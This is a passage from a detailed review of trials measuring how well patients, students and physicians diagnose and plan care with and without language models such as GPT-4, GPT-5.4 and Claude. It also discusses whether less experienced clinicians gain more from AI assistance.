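Another limitation of the Oxford trial is that participants acted out an illness they did not have. A person in pain can say where it hurts without consulting a script, and has a far stronger reason to get the answer right than someone earning £2.25. But the participants were not frightened, and they had an orderly description of their symptoms, written by doctors, whereas a real patient would have to notice the symptoms first. It is hard to say whether the trial overestimated or underestimated how well real patients would do, and the best check is to study people with real symptoms.

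The control group was free to search the web, and web search is the comparison that matters to a patient because almost anyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine. Some people also see this as a flaw, since it makes the chatbots look worse than a comparison with no help would. The result may apply less well outside Britain, because the British participants could use a free, reliable health service website and people elsewhere may have nothing as good. Search has also changed since 2024, when AI-written overviews were still in limited use, and a control group today would see many more of them.

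Bean and colleagues say on their project page that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is a broader claim than their trial supports. The trial supports it for naming conditions, but the groups did equally well at deciding where to seek care. The trial also cannot separate the effect of searching from that of people's own judgement, because the control group chose freely between them.

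### When the chatbot asks the questions

Someone who feels dizzy may not know the right question to ask, unlike a person who is checking a claim. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a dizzy patient. If one side of the body is also weak, the patient needs emergency care at once. If the patient skipped a meal, soon felt better and has no warning signs, brief advice on self-care might be enough. The best first reply may therefore be a short question with a few safety precautions. A long answer that covers every possibility can bury that question at the end.

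The evidence that chatbots help non-experts therefore applies best when the user can describe the problem fully. Students and non-specialist clinicians can do this better than patients because they have learned which findings to report. A chatbot has to ask patients for this information, as a doctor does when taking a history.

A large experiment with real symptoms suggests that chatbots can help patients to judge their own symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 American users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either standard questions from medical training or questions that the model chose.

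Breda and colleagues counted a chatbot as right if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. By this measure, the interviewing versions were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and versions that devised their own were right 72.1% of the time, but this difference was not significant.

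Random assignment makes this good evidence that asking questions recovers information users would otherwise leave out. The exact figures are less certain, because only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, clinicians evaluated 517 of those cases, and some people may have misremembered or misunderstood what their doctor told them. In addition, Google ran the study on its own system.

The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than lists that clinicians made from the same transcripts. However, these clinicians could not ask the patient anything themselves, so the comparison leaves out much of what a doctor does in a consultation.

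These scores measure what the chatbot suggested, not what the patient concluded, so the closest Oxford figure is the 69% of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, not the 34.5% of participants' answers that included one. Breda and colleagues did not test whether people picked the right diagnosis from the list or went to the right place for care, and they had no comparison group that searched the web instead of using the chatbot. An interview could get chatbots to suggest relevant conditions more often than they did in the Oxford study without helping people use those suggestions.

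Users also have to notice the chatbot's questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people discuss their own health questions with several Google prototypes. When one prototype placed its questions inside long answers, only one person in ten answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The team then built a version that showed its questions in one column and its answer so far in another, and people began to answer them.

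In a randomised comparison, 130 people tried both this version and an ordinary Gemini model. 90% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no question for the user. Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for using either in future. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than how well people judged their symptoms, and the Oxford participants were also quite satisfied with GPT-4o.

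Google has also tried a chatbot with patients who were about to see a doctor. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians followed each conversation live and did not need to stop any under the study's safety rules, but they stepped in with corrections or additions in up to six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, and a doctor saw every patient within days. The results are encouraging for supervised history-taking, but the study did not test whether a person alone at home would make a better decision with the chatbot.

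The most direct report of better decisions is about a dedicated symptom-assessment platform. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...*, summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues tracked what patients intended to do and what care they actually sought after using the platform. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Data on real care-seeking are more relevant than responses to vignettes, but a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison with people who searched the web.

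A trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search on a much larger scale than the Oxford trial. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants, who judged written cases using one or the other between April and July 2025. Searches in late 2026 found no published results from this trial, and no completed trial in which laypeople using a 2026 model outperformed people using a search engine.

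Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan are testing a chatbot designed to fix both problems found in the Oxford trial. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes their randomised trial of 220 people, which began in July 2026 and should finish a year later. To get the facts it needs from users, the new chatbot must ask targeted questions before it suggests anything. It then gives its answer in a fixed format, meant to be easier to understand, that lists the possible conditions, how likely each one is, and where to seek care. The control group has a standard chatbot, and everyone may search the web with AI overviews switched off. Both chatbots run on GPT-4o, so any difference between the groups will come from how the conversation is organised rather than from a more knowledgeable model.

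## How do physicians perform with a language model, without one, and against it?

Physicians with access to a language model score slightly higher on average than physicians without one, but a good model working alone often scores higher than either. Four randomised trials since late 2023 have compared all three on written cases. Unlike the laypeople in the Oxford trial, physicians can check a reply against their training, but their gains have been modest even with a much better model than GPT-4.

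In all four trials, the physicians without a language model could use ordinary references. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

### Diagnosis with GPT-4

In November and December 2023, Goh and colleagues tested 50 American physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 in residency. Almost all worked in internal medicine, and at least half had three years of practice or less. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases, and the typical participant finished five. The researchers chose the cases from a pool of 105, leaving out simple cases with few plausible diagnoses and extremely rare diseases.

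The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After the researchers allowed for differences between physicians and between cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (−4 to 8).

These percentages are scores for the doctors' written reasoning, not the share of patients they diagnosed correctly. The published medians are consistent with a scale of 19 marks per case, on which two percentage points would be less than half a mark.

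GPT-4 did not make these physicians worse on average, and a loss of more than about four points is unlikely given the confidence interval. The other measures also slightly favoured GPT-4. With it, the odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high (0.9 to 4.0), and physicians spent about 82 seconds less on each case (195 seconds less to 31 more). Neither difference was statistically significant.

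All 22 assisted physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chat window, so ignoring it does not explain the small gain. Inexperience could be part of the reason, since 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a chatbot at most once before the trial. GPT-4 changed scores by +5 points (−7 to 16) among physicians who used one more than once a month and by −0.5 points (−8 to 7) among the rest. These subgroups are too small to show whether practice helps.

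GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians (2 to 30), so the true advantage could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. This is the trial's least certain result because it rests on 18 answers, three for each of six cases, and repeated answers from one model to the same case tend to be alike. The researchers treated the comparison as exploratory, and it did not include the assisted physicians.

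Later work makes it more believable that a model can outscore doctors on written cases. The South African news service Medical Brief reported on a comparison between doctors and o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. With the limited information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, and the doctors did so in 50% to 55%. With more detail, the gap narrowed: o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores count correct diagnoses, so doctors writing out less of their reasoning cannot explain the gap.

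### Management decisions with GPT-4

A second trial by the same research group had a more encouraging result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians, 67 of them fully qualified, on management, meaning decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024. This paper is the published version of the management study with the low percentages mentioned earlier.

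The best plan often depends on more than the disease. Suppose a scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in a patient's upper lung that may well be cancer. An immediate biopsy might be right if the patient is unlikely to come back, or a scheduled one if the health system can be relied on to follow up. Another type of scan might be better for a patient who is reluctant to have a biopsy, and just repeating the imaging from time to time might make sense for one with a short life expectancy.

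Each physician had an hour for five cases based on real patients. The cases revealed information in stages, so physicians had to revise their plans. On average, physicians with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available marks and those without it earned 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), which is clear evidence that GPT-4 improved physicians' performance.

The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone five times on each case, and it averaged 43.7%. The assisted physicians scored about the same, though the true difference could be anywhere from 9 points in GPT-4's favour to 7 in the physicians'. GPT-4 scored 7.3 points higher than the unaided physicians (−0.7 to 15.4), slightly short of statistical significance. The trial therefore gives better evidence that GPT-4 helps physicians than that it outperforms them.

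The newer model o1 scored 89% on five management cases, compared with 34% for 46 doctors using conventional resources, according to Medical Brief. The control group in the GPT-4 trial also had 46 doctors, with a median score of 34.4%, so these are almost certainly the same cases. If so, o1 alone scored about twice as high as the physicians who had GPT-4. A doctor could match GPT-4 on these cases, but a doctor using o1 would have to improve a plan that already earned most of the marks, or at least avoid making it worse.

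### Why did GPT-4 help more with management?

Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each management case (17 to 221 seconds), whereas those in the diagnostic trial were, if anything, faster. They may have done better on the management cases partly because the chatbot made them stop and think, but the extra time seems to explain only a little of the gain. Each additional minute was associated with about 0.6 more points, and the advantage was still 5.4 points (1.7 to 9.0) after the researchers adjusted for time.

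Answer length seems to matter more. The rubric gave marks for appropriate content and deducted none for errors, so longer answers had more chances to earn marks. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). By this estimate, about 43% of the advantage was associated with longer answers.

This part of the gain may still be real. An answer may be longer because GPT-4 reminded the physician of a necessary test, or because the physician pasted in a paragraph of generalities. The adjustment for length cannot distinguish between these cases, so the benefit to patients could be as large as the full 6.5 points suggest, or much smaller.

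A rubric without penalties could also miss dangerous advice, so the researchers had the answers rated for possible harm. They found little difference between the groups. The raters judged 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it capable of severe harm. Answers with a high likelihood of harm were somewhat more common with GPT-4 (4.2% against 2.9%), while medium-likelihood answers were less common (8.5% against 11.4%). GPT-4 helped physicians include more of what a patient needed, but there is no sign that it made their plans safer.

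A second opinion may also be easier to use in management than in diagnosis, although the trial's results count against this explanation. Among the types of question in the trial, the estimated gain was largest on those about diagnosis. The explanation is still plausible because a physician who has settled on one diagnosis has to give it up to accept a different one from GPT-4, but can add a follow-up appointment or a conversation about the patient's wishes without giving up anything.

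| Type of question | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 56.8% | 45.8% | 12.1 (3.1 to 21.0) |
| Factual recall | 62.9% | 53.8% | 9.6 (−3.1 to 22.3) |
| Specific to the case | 42.4% | 34.9% | 6.2 (2.4 to 9.9) |
| Management decisions | 40.5% | 33.4% | 6.1 (2.5 to 9.7) |
| General management knowledge | 29.4% | 26.5% | 3.3 (−1.3 to 7.9) |

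The intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that GPT-4 helps more with diagnosis than with management. But physicians gained 12 points on diagnosis here, which suggests that they can make use of GPT-4 for that task.

The results of the two trials may be consistent. Scores on individual cases had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of about 16 points in both trials, so the gain was roughly 0.1 standard deviations in the diagnostic trial and 0.4 in the management trial. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be the same. The management trial had almost twice as many physicians, so it had a better chance of detecting a modest benefit.

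The researchers suggest that a future trial add a third group to measure how much of the benefit comes from slowing down. Its members would be prompted to pause and consider other factors, but would have no language model. If they did as well as the assisted group, hospitals could get the same improvement from a checklist.

### Specialist questions with GPT-5.4

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians access to GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4. With their short set of instructions, it was the strongest model on their test at the time. Their physicians were also more familiar with AI. Of the 101, 47 said they used it daily or often, whereas only eight of the 50 in the 2023 diagnostic trial had used a chatbot every week. If the gain in 2023 was small mainly because the models were weak and the physicians were unfamiliar with AI, it should have been much larger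 this time.

Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two they had only internet search and standard references, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI tools made for doctors. This produced 606 plans, 202 under each condition.

The score, called F1, is an average of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a physician's recommendations that specialists rated appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the physician recommended. An action counted eight times as much if omitting or misusing it could cause moderate rather than mild harm, and 24 times as much if it could cause severe harm. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, so a plan cannot score well just by being long, unlike in the GPT-4 management trial.

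Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The differences were statistically significant, but Wu and colleagues describe them as modest. The assisted physicians still scored below leading models that answered the same cases alone.

Differences in prompting are a weaker explanation here than in the diagnostic trial, because Wu and colleagues gave the physicians and the models nearly identical instructions, which asked for a complete plan. But the physicians still had to decide what to ask GPT-5.4, and most asked little, with an average of 1.8 exchanges per case when they used it. Physicians who sent more messages did not score higher, so telling doctors to chat for longer would probably not help.

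The researchers then compared the chats with the final plans in 222 cases handled by 72 of the physicians. GPT-5.4 had often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. The Oxford participants lost information at the same point, but these physicians were fully qualified and were choosing between ordinary medical actions. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reported that the physicians "frequently ignored the AI's good advice". Some may have rejected the advice and others overlooked it.

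The physicians had also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 missed. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated the score each physician would have earned by adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plan. These combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's side of the conversations.

This can happen when the physician adopts only some of the model's useful suggestions. Suppose a patient needs ten things. The physician thinks of five of them, and GPT-5.4 suggests seven, including four of the physician's five. Together, the two lists cover eight. But if the physician adopts only one of the model's three new suggestions, the final plan contains six, more than the physician's original five but fewer than GPT-5.4's seven.

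Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would also have added its bad ones, which the score penalizes, so the good ones must have outweighed them. However, the calculation does not prove synergy, because it compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4's replies to the physicians' often brief questions, not with the best score a model got when given the full case and careful instructions. No one tested whether physicians would do this well if told to include every suggestion.

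The true gap between the physicians and the models may be somewhat smaller than the gap in their scores. A computer program graded the plans and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might take for granted and a model tends to spell out. The researchers also created the list of possible actions by asking eight language models for good and bad suggestions, which specialists then rated. The list therefore probably covers what models recommend better than it covers doctors' less usual ideas. These features distort the comparison between doctors and models more than the comparison between doctors with and without AI, because the same rules applied to all the doctors' plans.

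A model that outscores physicians is not necessarily safe. Among the 24 AI systems in the main comparison, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for a plan to do nothing. Palmer reports rates of 2.9% to 5.4% for the four systems built for clinicians, which look up medical sources before they answer, and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models.

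The ranking is not settled, though. Palmer also reports that a June 2026 study from NYU Langone Health found that two clinical tools did worse than leading general models on three sets of questions. The choice of test can therefore change which model counts as the best one working alone, and how far physicians fall short of it.

### Rheumatology with a certified tool

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model for clinicians that retrieves medical sources. Unlike general chatbots, which are not sold as medical devices, it has carried the European Union's CE mark since March 2025. The mark allows its maker to sell it for medical use. The trial's registry entry, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, dates the work to between October 2025 and February 2026.

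MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the results of the trial, in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to work with or without the tool. About a quarter were rheumatologists. The rest were non-specialists for this task, from fields such as general internal medicine, nephrology and endocrinology. Under the registered design, the control group could use any resource except a language model.

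All participants saw the same three cases, which came from published reports. One patient was a 61-year-old man with tinnitus, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the eyes and inner ears. Another had dermatomyositis, which inflames the skin and muscles, and the third had familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that causes bouts of fever. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses for each case and said how likely each one was.

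| | With Prof. Valmed | Without it | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | not reported |

The tool made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on the main measure. Each group gave about 120 answers, so the gap of 1.7 points comes to about two answers. If every answer is treated as independent, the uncertainty is roughly 12 points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a real gain or loss of several points. The 10-point advantage on the more lenient measure was not statistically significant either, and some of it may have arisen because doctors could list the tool's suggestion alongside their own.

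The tool's score of 33.3% is, on its own, weak evidence of how good it is at rheumatology, because there were only three cases. If it had gotten one more case right every time, its score would have doubled. The trial is better evidence of how physicians used the tool, because the 41 people in each group worked on the same problems.

The physicians in the assisted group were right 22% of the time before they consulted the tool and 11 points more often afterward. The control group, which had ordinary references, did just as well as the assisted group. The tool apparently gave physicians about as much as they could have found for themselves, in less than half the time. A before-and-after study would have shown only the 11-point gain, and readers would probably have considered the tool a success.

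Saving almost two minutes per case is the strongest result in the tool's favour. That would matter a great deal in a busy clinic if accuracy were high, but two thirds of the leading diagnoses were wrong with or without the tool. The time saved also seems to depend on the task. A physician naming three diseases can copy them from the screen. But writing a management plan with the model requires reading its advice and fitting it to the patient, and this took longer with GPT-4 than writing the plan without it.

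The assisted physicians' confidence also rose more than their accuracy. Average confidence went from 39% before they used the tool to 57% afterwards, while accuracy went from 22% to 33%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. About two thirds of the users called the tool trustworthy and more than 80% said they would use it again, but only 36% found it easy to correct mistakes when using it. Physicians in the control group were overconfident too, so the tool was not the only cause.

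According to MedPage Today, exploratory analyses found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. The assisted physicians did about as well as the tool on both measures, which is consistent with most of them having adopted its list. The physicians who used GPT-5.4 instead under-relied on it and left out good advice. Generalists may find it easier to discard one item from a long management plan than to overrule a tool on a disease they have hardly ever seen, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

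### The average gain across studies

Pooling trials gives a steadier estimate than a single trial of 50 or 100 physicians. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). An update through June 2026 covered 42 studies and found an effect of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

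If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means that a typical assisted physician would score higher than about 59% of unaided physicians. If one physician were picked at random from each group, the assisted one would score higher about 56% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the model made no difference.

On the rubric from the 2023 diagnostic trial, the same effect would be a gain of about three and a half percentage points, which the trial was too small to detect reliably. The average is also less than half the gain of 0.53 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for generative AI across many kinds of work. Physicians who already have good references and years of training may have less to gain.

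The narrow interval describes the average, not the result a particular hospital should expect. Tretow and colleagues found that the benefit varied substantially between studies, and the update found large differences between specialties and between models. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The pooled figure also does not include the models' scores when working alone.

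The estimate hardly changed, although the number of studies nearly tripled. Calculated from the two published intervals, the average effect in the studies added in the update would be about 0.23, barely more than the earlier 0.20. Some of these studies probably tested older models, since medical studies can take a year or more to be published. Still, the average gain for physicians who used language models hardly grew during a period when the models improved greatly.

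## Do less experienced clinicians gain more than specialists?

In most studies that compare them, less experienced clinicians gained more from AI than specialists did. This may be mainly because the model in these studies was usually better than the less experienced clinicians but no better than the specialists, so the specialists had less to learn from it.

If inexperience itself explains the benefit, juniors will keep gaining more than specialists however good the models become. If the benefit instead depends on how much better the model is than the doctor, specialists should start to gain as models overtake them.

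### Studies that split doctors by experience

In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2026) showed MRI images of 127 brain tumours to three trainee radiologists and two board-certified neuroradiologists. Each reader named up to three possible diagnoses, then saw three suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and could revise their answer. The trainees' leading diagnosis was right 48.0% of the time before they saw the suggestions and 58.8% after. The neuroradiologists improved from 69.3% to 71.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

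Results were similar, on a smaller scale, for nerve disease. *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* (De Lorenzo, Moretti and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real cases of polyneuropathy, a disorder of many nerves at once with many possible causes. After seeing GPT-4o's suggestions, 17 neurologists who did not specialise in nerve disease included the right condition in their list of possible diagnoses 81.5% of the time, up from 77.5%. For 19 specialists, the figure rose from 90.2% to 90.8%.

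Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies*, tested an image-reading model rather than a language model. Their readers were two first-year radiology residents who had never read a knee MRI and two final-year residents who had read at least 70 under supervision.

The table compares accuracy without and with AI in these studies and three others.

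| Task | Model, with its score alone | Less experienced doctors | More experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, leading diagnosis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50.4% | 48.0% to 58.8% | 69.3% to 71.3% |
| Brain tumours, any of three diagnoses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85.0% | 62.5% to 81.1% | 80.7% to 90.2% |
| Polyneuropathy, leading diagnosis | GPT-4o, 65.5% | 63.0% to 65.4% | 78.1% to 78.7% |
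| Polyneuropathy, whole differential | GPT-4o, 82.0% | 77.5% to 81.5% | 90.2% to 90.8% |
| Knee MRI findings | Purpose-built image model, 79% | 72% to 76% | 82% to 82% |
| Stroke treatment | DeepSeek-R1 in a guided set-up, 83.0% on earlier cases | 60.0% to 84.6% | No significant gain |
| Rare blood diseases | o1-preview, 70.3% on a larger set (any of ten diagnoses) | Significant gain | No significant gain |
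| Rare orthopaedic diseases | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 90% | 42.2% to 68.8% | 58.7% to 83.3% |

Every row except the last fits the idea that juniors gain more, but several of the studies are weak evidence about specialists. Only two of the 12 doctors in the stroke study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, were experts, so even a sizeable gain for experts might not have reached statistical significance. The paper also reports that one physician judged each of the 161 cases, yet its confidence intervals are narrow enough to imply roughly 2,000 decisions, about as many as if all 12 physicians had judged every case.

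In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the four levels of doctor no longer differed significantly once they had seen the model's ten suggested diagnoses. The groups were so small that a fairly large gap could remain without reaching significance, so this doesn't prove that the doctors had become equally good. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the suggestions themselves, because the doctors did not improve significantly again when they also saw the model's reasoning.

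In the brain tumour study, some of what the trainees learned from Claude may have come from a neuroradiologist. Claude received the images along with a structured report, in which a neuroradiologist with ten years' experience had described each tumour's size, shape, location and other features. The trainees had only the images and the patient's age and sex. A trainee reading a new scan in a hospital would not have such a report to give the model.

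### Is there simply less room at the top?

A doctor who is right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points, while one who is right half the time can improve by up to 50. This limit, called a ceiling effect, could make specialists seem to benefit less even if AI corrected the same share of their mistakes. One way to allow for it is to compare the proportion by which each group's error rate fell.

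When the brain tumour readers listed three diagnoses, the trainees gained 18.6 points and the neuroradiologists 9.5, but each group's error rate fell by about half. The neuroradiologists gained less only because they had fewer errors to correct. This ceiling effect explains much less of the difference in other results. On the leading diagnosis, the trainees' error rate fell by 21% and the neuroradiologists' by 7%. For the polyneuropathy differentials, the falls were 18% and 6%.

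The stroke researchers also suspected that their experts had little room to improve, and their other figures fit this. Without AI, the doctors as a whole were right 73.1% of the time. Three of the less experienced groups scored between 60% and 67%, so the remaining doctors must have scored well above the average.

The same study hints that how much doctors gain from AI depends more on their starting accuracy than on their specialty. Junior stroke specialists and senior non-specialists both started at 66.7% accuracy and improved by similar amounts with AI, the specialists to 83.3% and the non-specialists to 85.0%.

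### How far ahead is the model?

Whether the model was more accurate than the doctors to begin with predicts their gains better than the ceiling does. In the brain, nerve, knee and orthopaedic rows of the table, the four groups that scored higher unaided than the model did alone gained between zero and two points. The eight that started below the model gained between 2.4 and 27 points.

The neuroradiologists offer the clearest comparison because they were ahead of Claude on one measure and behind it on the other. They were 19 points ahead on the leading diagnosis and gained two, but were four points behind on the list of three and gained nearly ten. Their experience and the tumours were the same in both cases, though a list is also easier to improve than a single diagnosis.

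This comparison is partly circular because the model's lead and the doctors' gain are both calculated from the doctors' unaided score. If a group happened to do badly without AI, both numbers would be too high. That could exaggerate the relationship, but it is unlikely to account for all of it, because the orthopaedic doctors trailed the model by 31 to 48 points.

De Lorenzo and colleagues report the polyneuropathy specialists' unaided accuracy as 74% in their abstract and 78.1% in their tables. Both figures are well above GPT-4o's accuracy, which would explain why the specialists changed their answers in only 9.1% of cases after seeing its suggestions, compared with 21.8% for the non-specialists.

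Juniors also followed the knee model more readily. When its answer differed from their earlier reading, first-year residents switched to it about 80% of the time and final-year residents a little over half the time. Switching this often is useful only if the model is usually right. The first-years' changes were correct 71% of the time for findings the model read well, but only half the time for findings it read badly, even though a red label on the screen marked the model as unreliable for those findings.

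Vuskov and colleagues left specialists out partly because they did not expect a model that scored between junior and senior residents to make experts more accurate. That was a sensible use of experts' time, but if researchers mostly test specialists on tasks where models are weak, or don't test them at all, few studies will give specialists a chance to benefit from AI.

With Claude's help, the trainees reading brain scans got the leading diagnosis right 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the trainees alone and 50.4% for Claude alone. Claude's list contained the right tumour 85% of the time, but often in second or third place. In some of those cases, the trainees apparently recognised the right answer after failing to think of it themselves.

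### Senior doctors who gained about as much

The clearest exception is *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which the 27 intermediate doctors gained 26.6 points and the 15 senior doctors gained 24.7. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The seniors' error rate fell more, by 60% compared with 46% for the intermediate group.

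This result is expected if the benefit depends on how much more accurate the model is than the doctors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than those in the brain and nerve studies, was right on 90% of the cases, far above either group. All 42 doctors improved, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points. Of their 1,680 answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong.

Senior orthopaedic doctors may not be experts in these diseases, though. The cases included inherited nerve and muscle disorders that an orthopaedic surgeon may see only a few times in a career, and the senior doctors got 41% of the cases wrong without help. The study shows that senior doctors can benefit from help, but not that specialists in these diseases benefit as much as novices.

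*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger counter-evidence. The study tested 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, more readers than all the studies in the table combined. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. Radiologists who performed worse unaided did not consistently gain more either. Whether the AI helped depended heavily on whether it was right about the X-ray.

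This result is compatible with other studies in which trainees gained more than specialists. Radiologists differ less from one another than a first-year resident differs from a consultant, so there is less variation for experience to predict. But the result is evidence against using years of experience to decide which of a hospital's qualified radiologists should get an AI tool.

Regression to the mean makes claims about the weakest performers particularly easy to get wrong. Suppose two residents would each average 60 correct cases in 100, but by luck one scores 52 on the first test and the other 68. Both will probably score about 60 on a second test, so the "weaker" resident will seem to gain eight points and the "stronger" one to lose eight, even if neither has any help.

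Regression to the mean cannot explain the differences in the table, because the studies grouped doctors by training or job title, not test score. It would be a problem if someone sorted the same doctors by their first score and reported that the bottom half gained most. Among the intermediate orthopaedic doctors, the correlation between unaided score and gain was almost zero (−0.009). Luck in the unaided scores and ceiling effects both tend to push this correlation below zero, so the result is mild evidence that the weaker doctors within that grade did not benefit more. For the seniors, the correlation was −0.45, which could be chance with 15 people.

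The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. The brain, nerve, blood and orthopaedic studies only compared doctors' performance before and after they saw the AI's answers, and a second look alone may well help juniors more, since they have more mistakes to catch. The knee residents always read the scans unaided first and with the model four weeks later. First-years who had never read a knee MRI before the study could have improved a good deal in those four weeks. The stroke study avoided this problem by randomly assigning cases to assisted or unassisted review, and junior non-specialists still scored about 25 points higher with AI.

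### Medical students who beat the model

A randomised trial provides better evidence that novices can gain a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students at a German university three written cases. All the students could use websites and books, and half could also use ChatGPT-4o.

The assisted students' leading diagnosis was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for ChatGPT's own leading suggestion. Such synergy, where a human-AI team outperforms both the human and the AI alone, is rare in this literature.

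The gain from ChatGPT was probably smaller than 45 points. Students in the assisted group first answered each case without it, and the paper's figures for confidence and overconfidence imply that they were right about 46% of the time. That was about 14 points better than the control group, presumably because the assisted group happened to include more of the stronger students. With ChatGPT, they gained about 31 points from there, still more than any group of doctors in the table.

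The lead over ChatGPT is six answers out of 102, and Roemer and colleagues give no significance test for it. The lead also depends on a single case. The published percentages for the lupus case repeat the overall ones, apparently by mistake, but the number of correct answers can be calculated from the totals, as follows.

| Correct leading diagnoses | Control group | Assisted students | ChatGPT-4o |
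|---|---|---|---|
| Vasculitis and lupus cases (68 answers) | 14 | 61 | 67 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis case (34 answers) | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| All three cases (102 answers) | 33 | 79 | 73 |

On the vasculitis and lupus cases, the assisted students followed the usual pattern and did slightly worse than the model. None of the control group recognised the vasculitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, while 29 of the 34 assisted students did. ChatGPT was much better at these two cases than the students were on their own, and the assisted students mostly followed its advice.

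They made up the difference on the rheumatoid arthritis case. The patient was a 20-year-old woman, and in 23 of the 34 conversations ChatGPT suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. Many students knew this was wrong, and two of them asked ChatGPT about the age limit and kept their original diagnosis.

But the students gave only 18 correct answers on this case with assistance, down from 25 on their own. If all the students who had the right answer had kept it, the group would have comfortably beaten ChatGPT. Synergy was possible because the students were better at diagnosing a common disease, while ChatGPT was better at diagnosing the rare ones.

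The conditions were also favourable to the students. They used a standard prompt, and staff made them repeat it if they left out part of the case. ChatGPT therefore always had all the case details, unlike in the Oxford trial of patients. The cases came from public teaching material and described typical features of each disease. In the ALLIANCE trial, the rheumatology tool was right only a third of the time on its own, and doctors did no better with it than with ordinary references.

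### Clinics with few specialists

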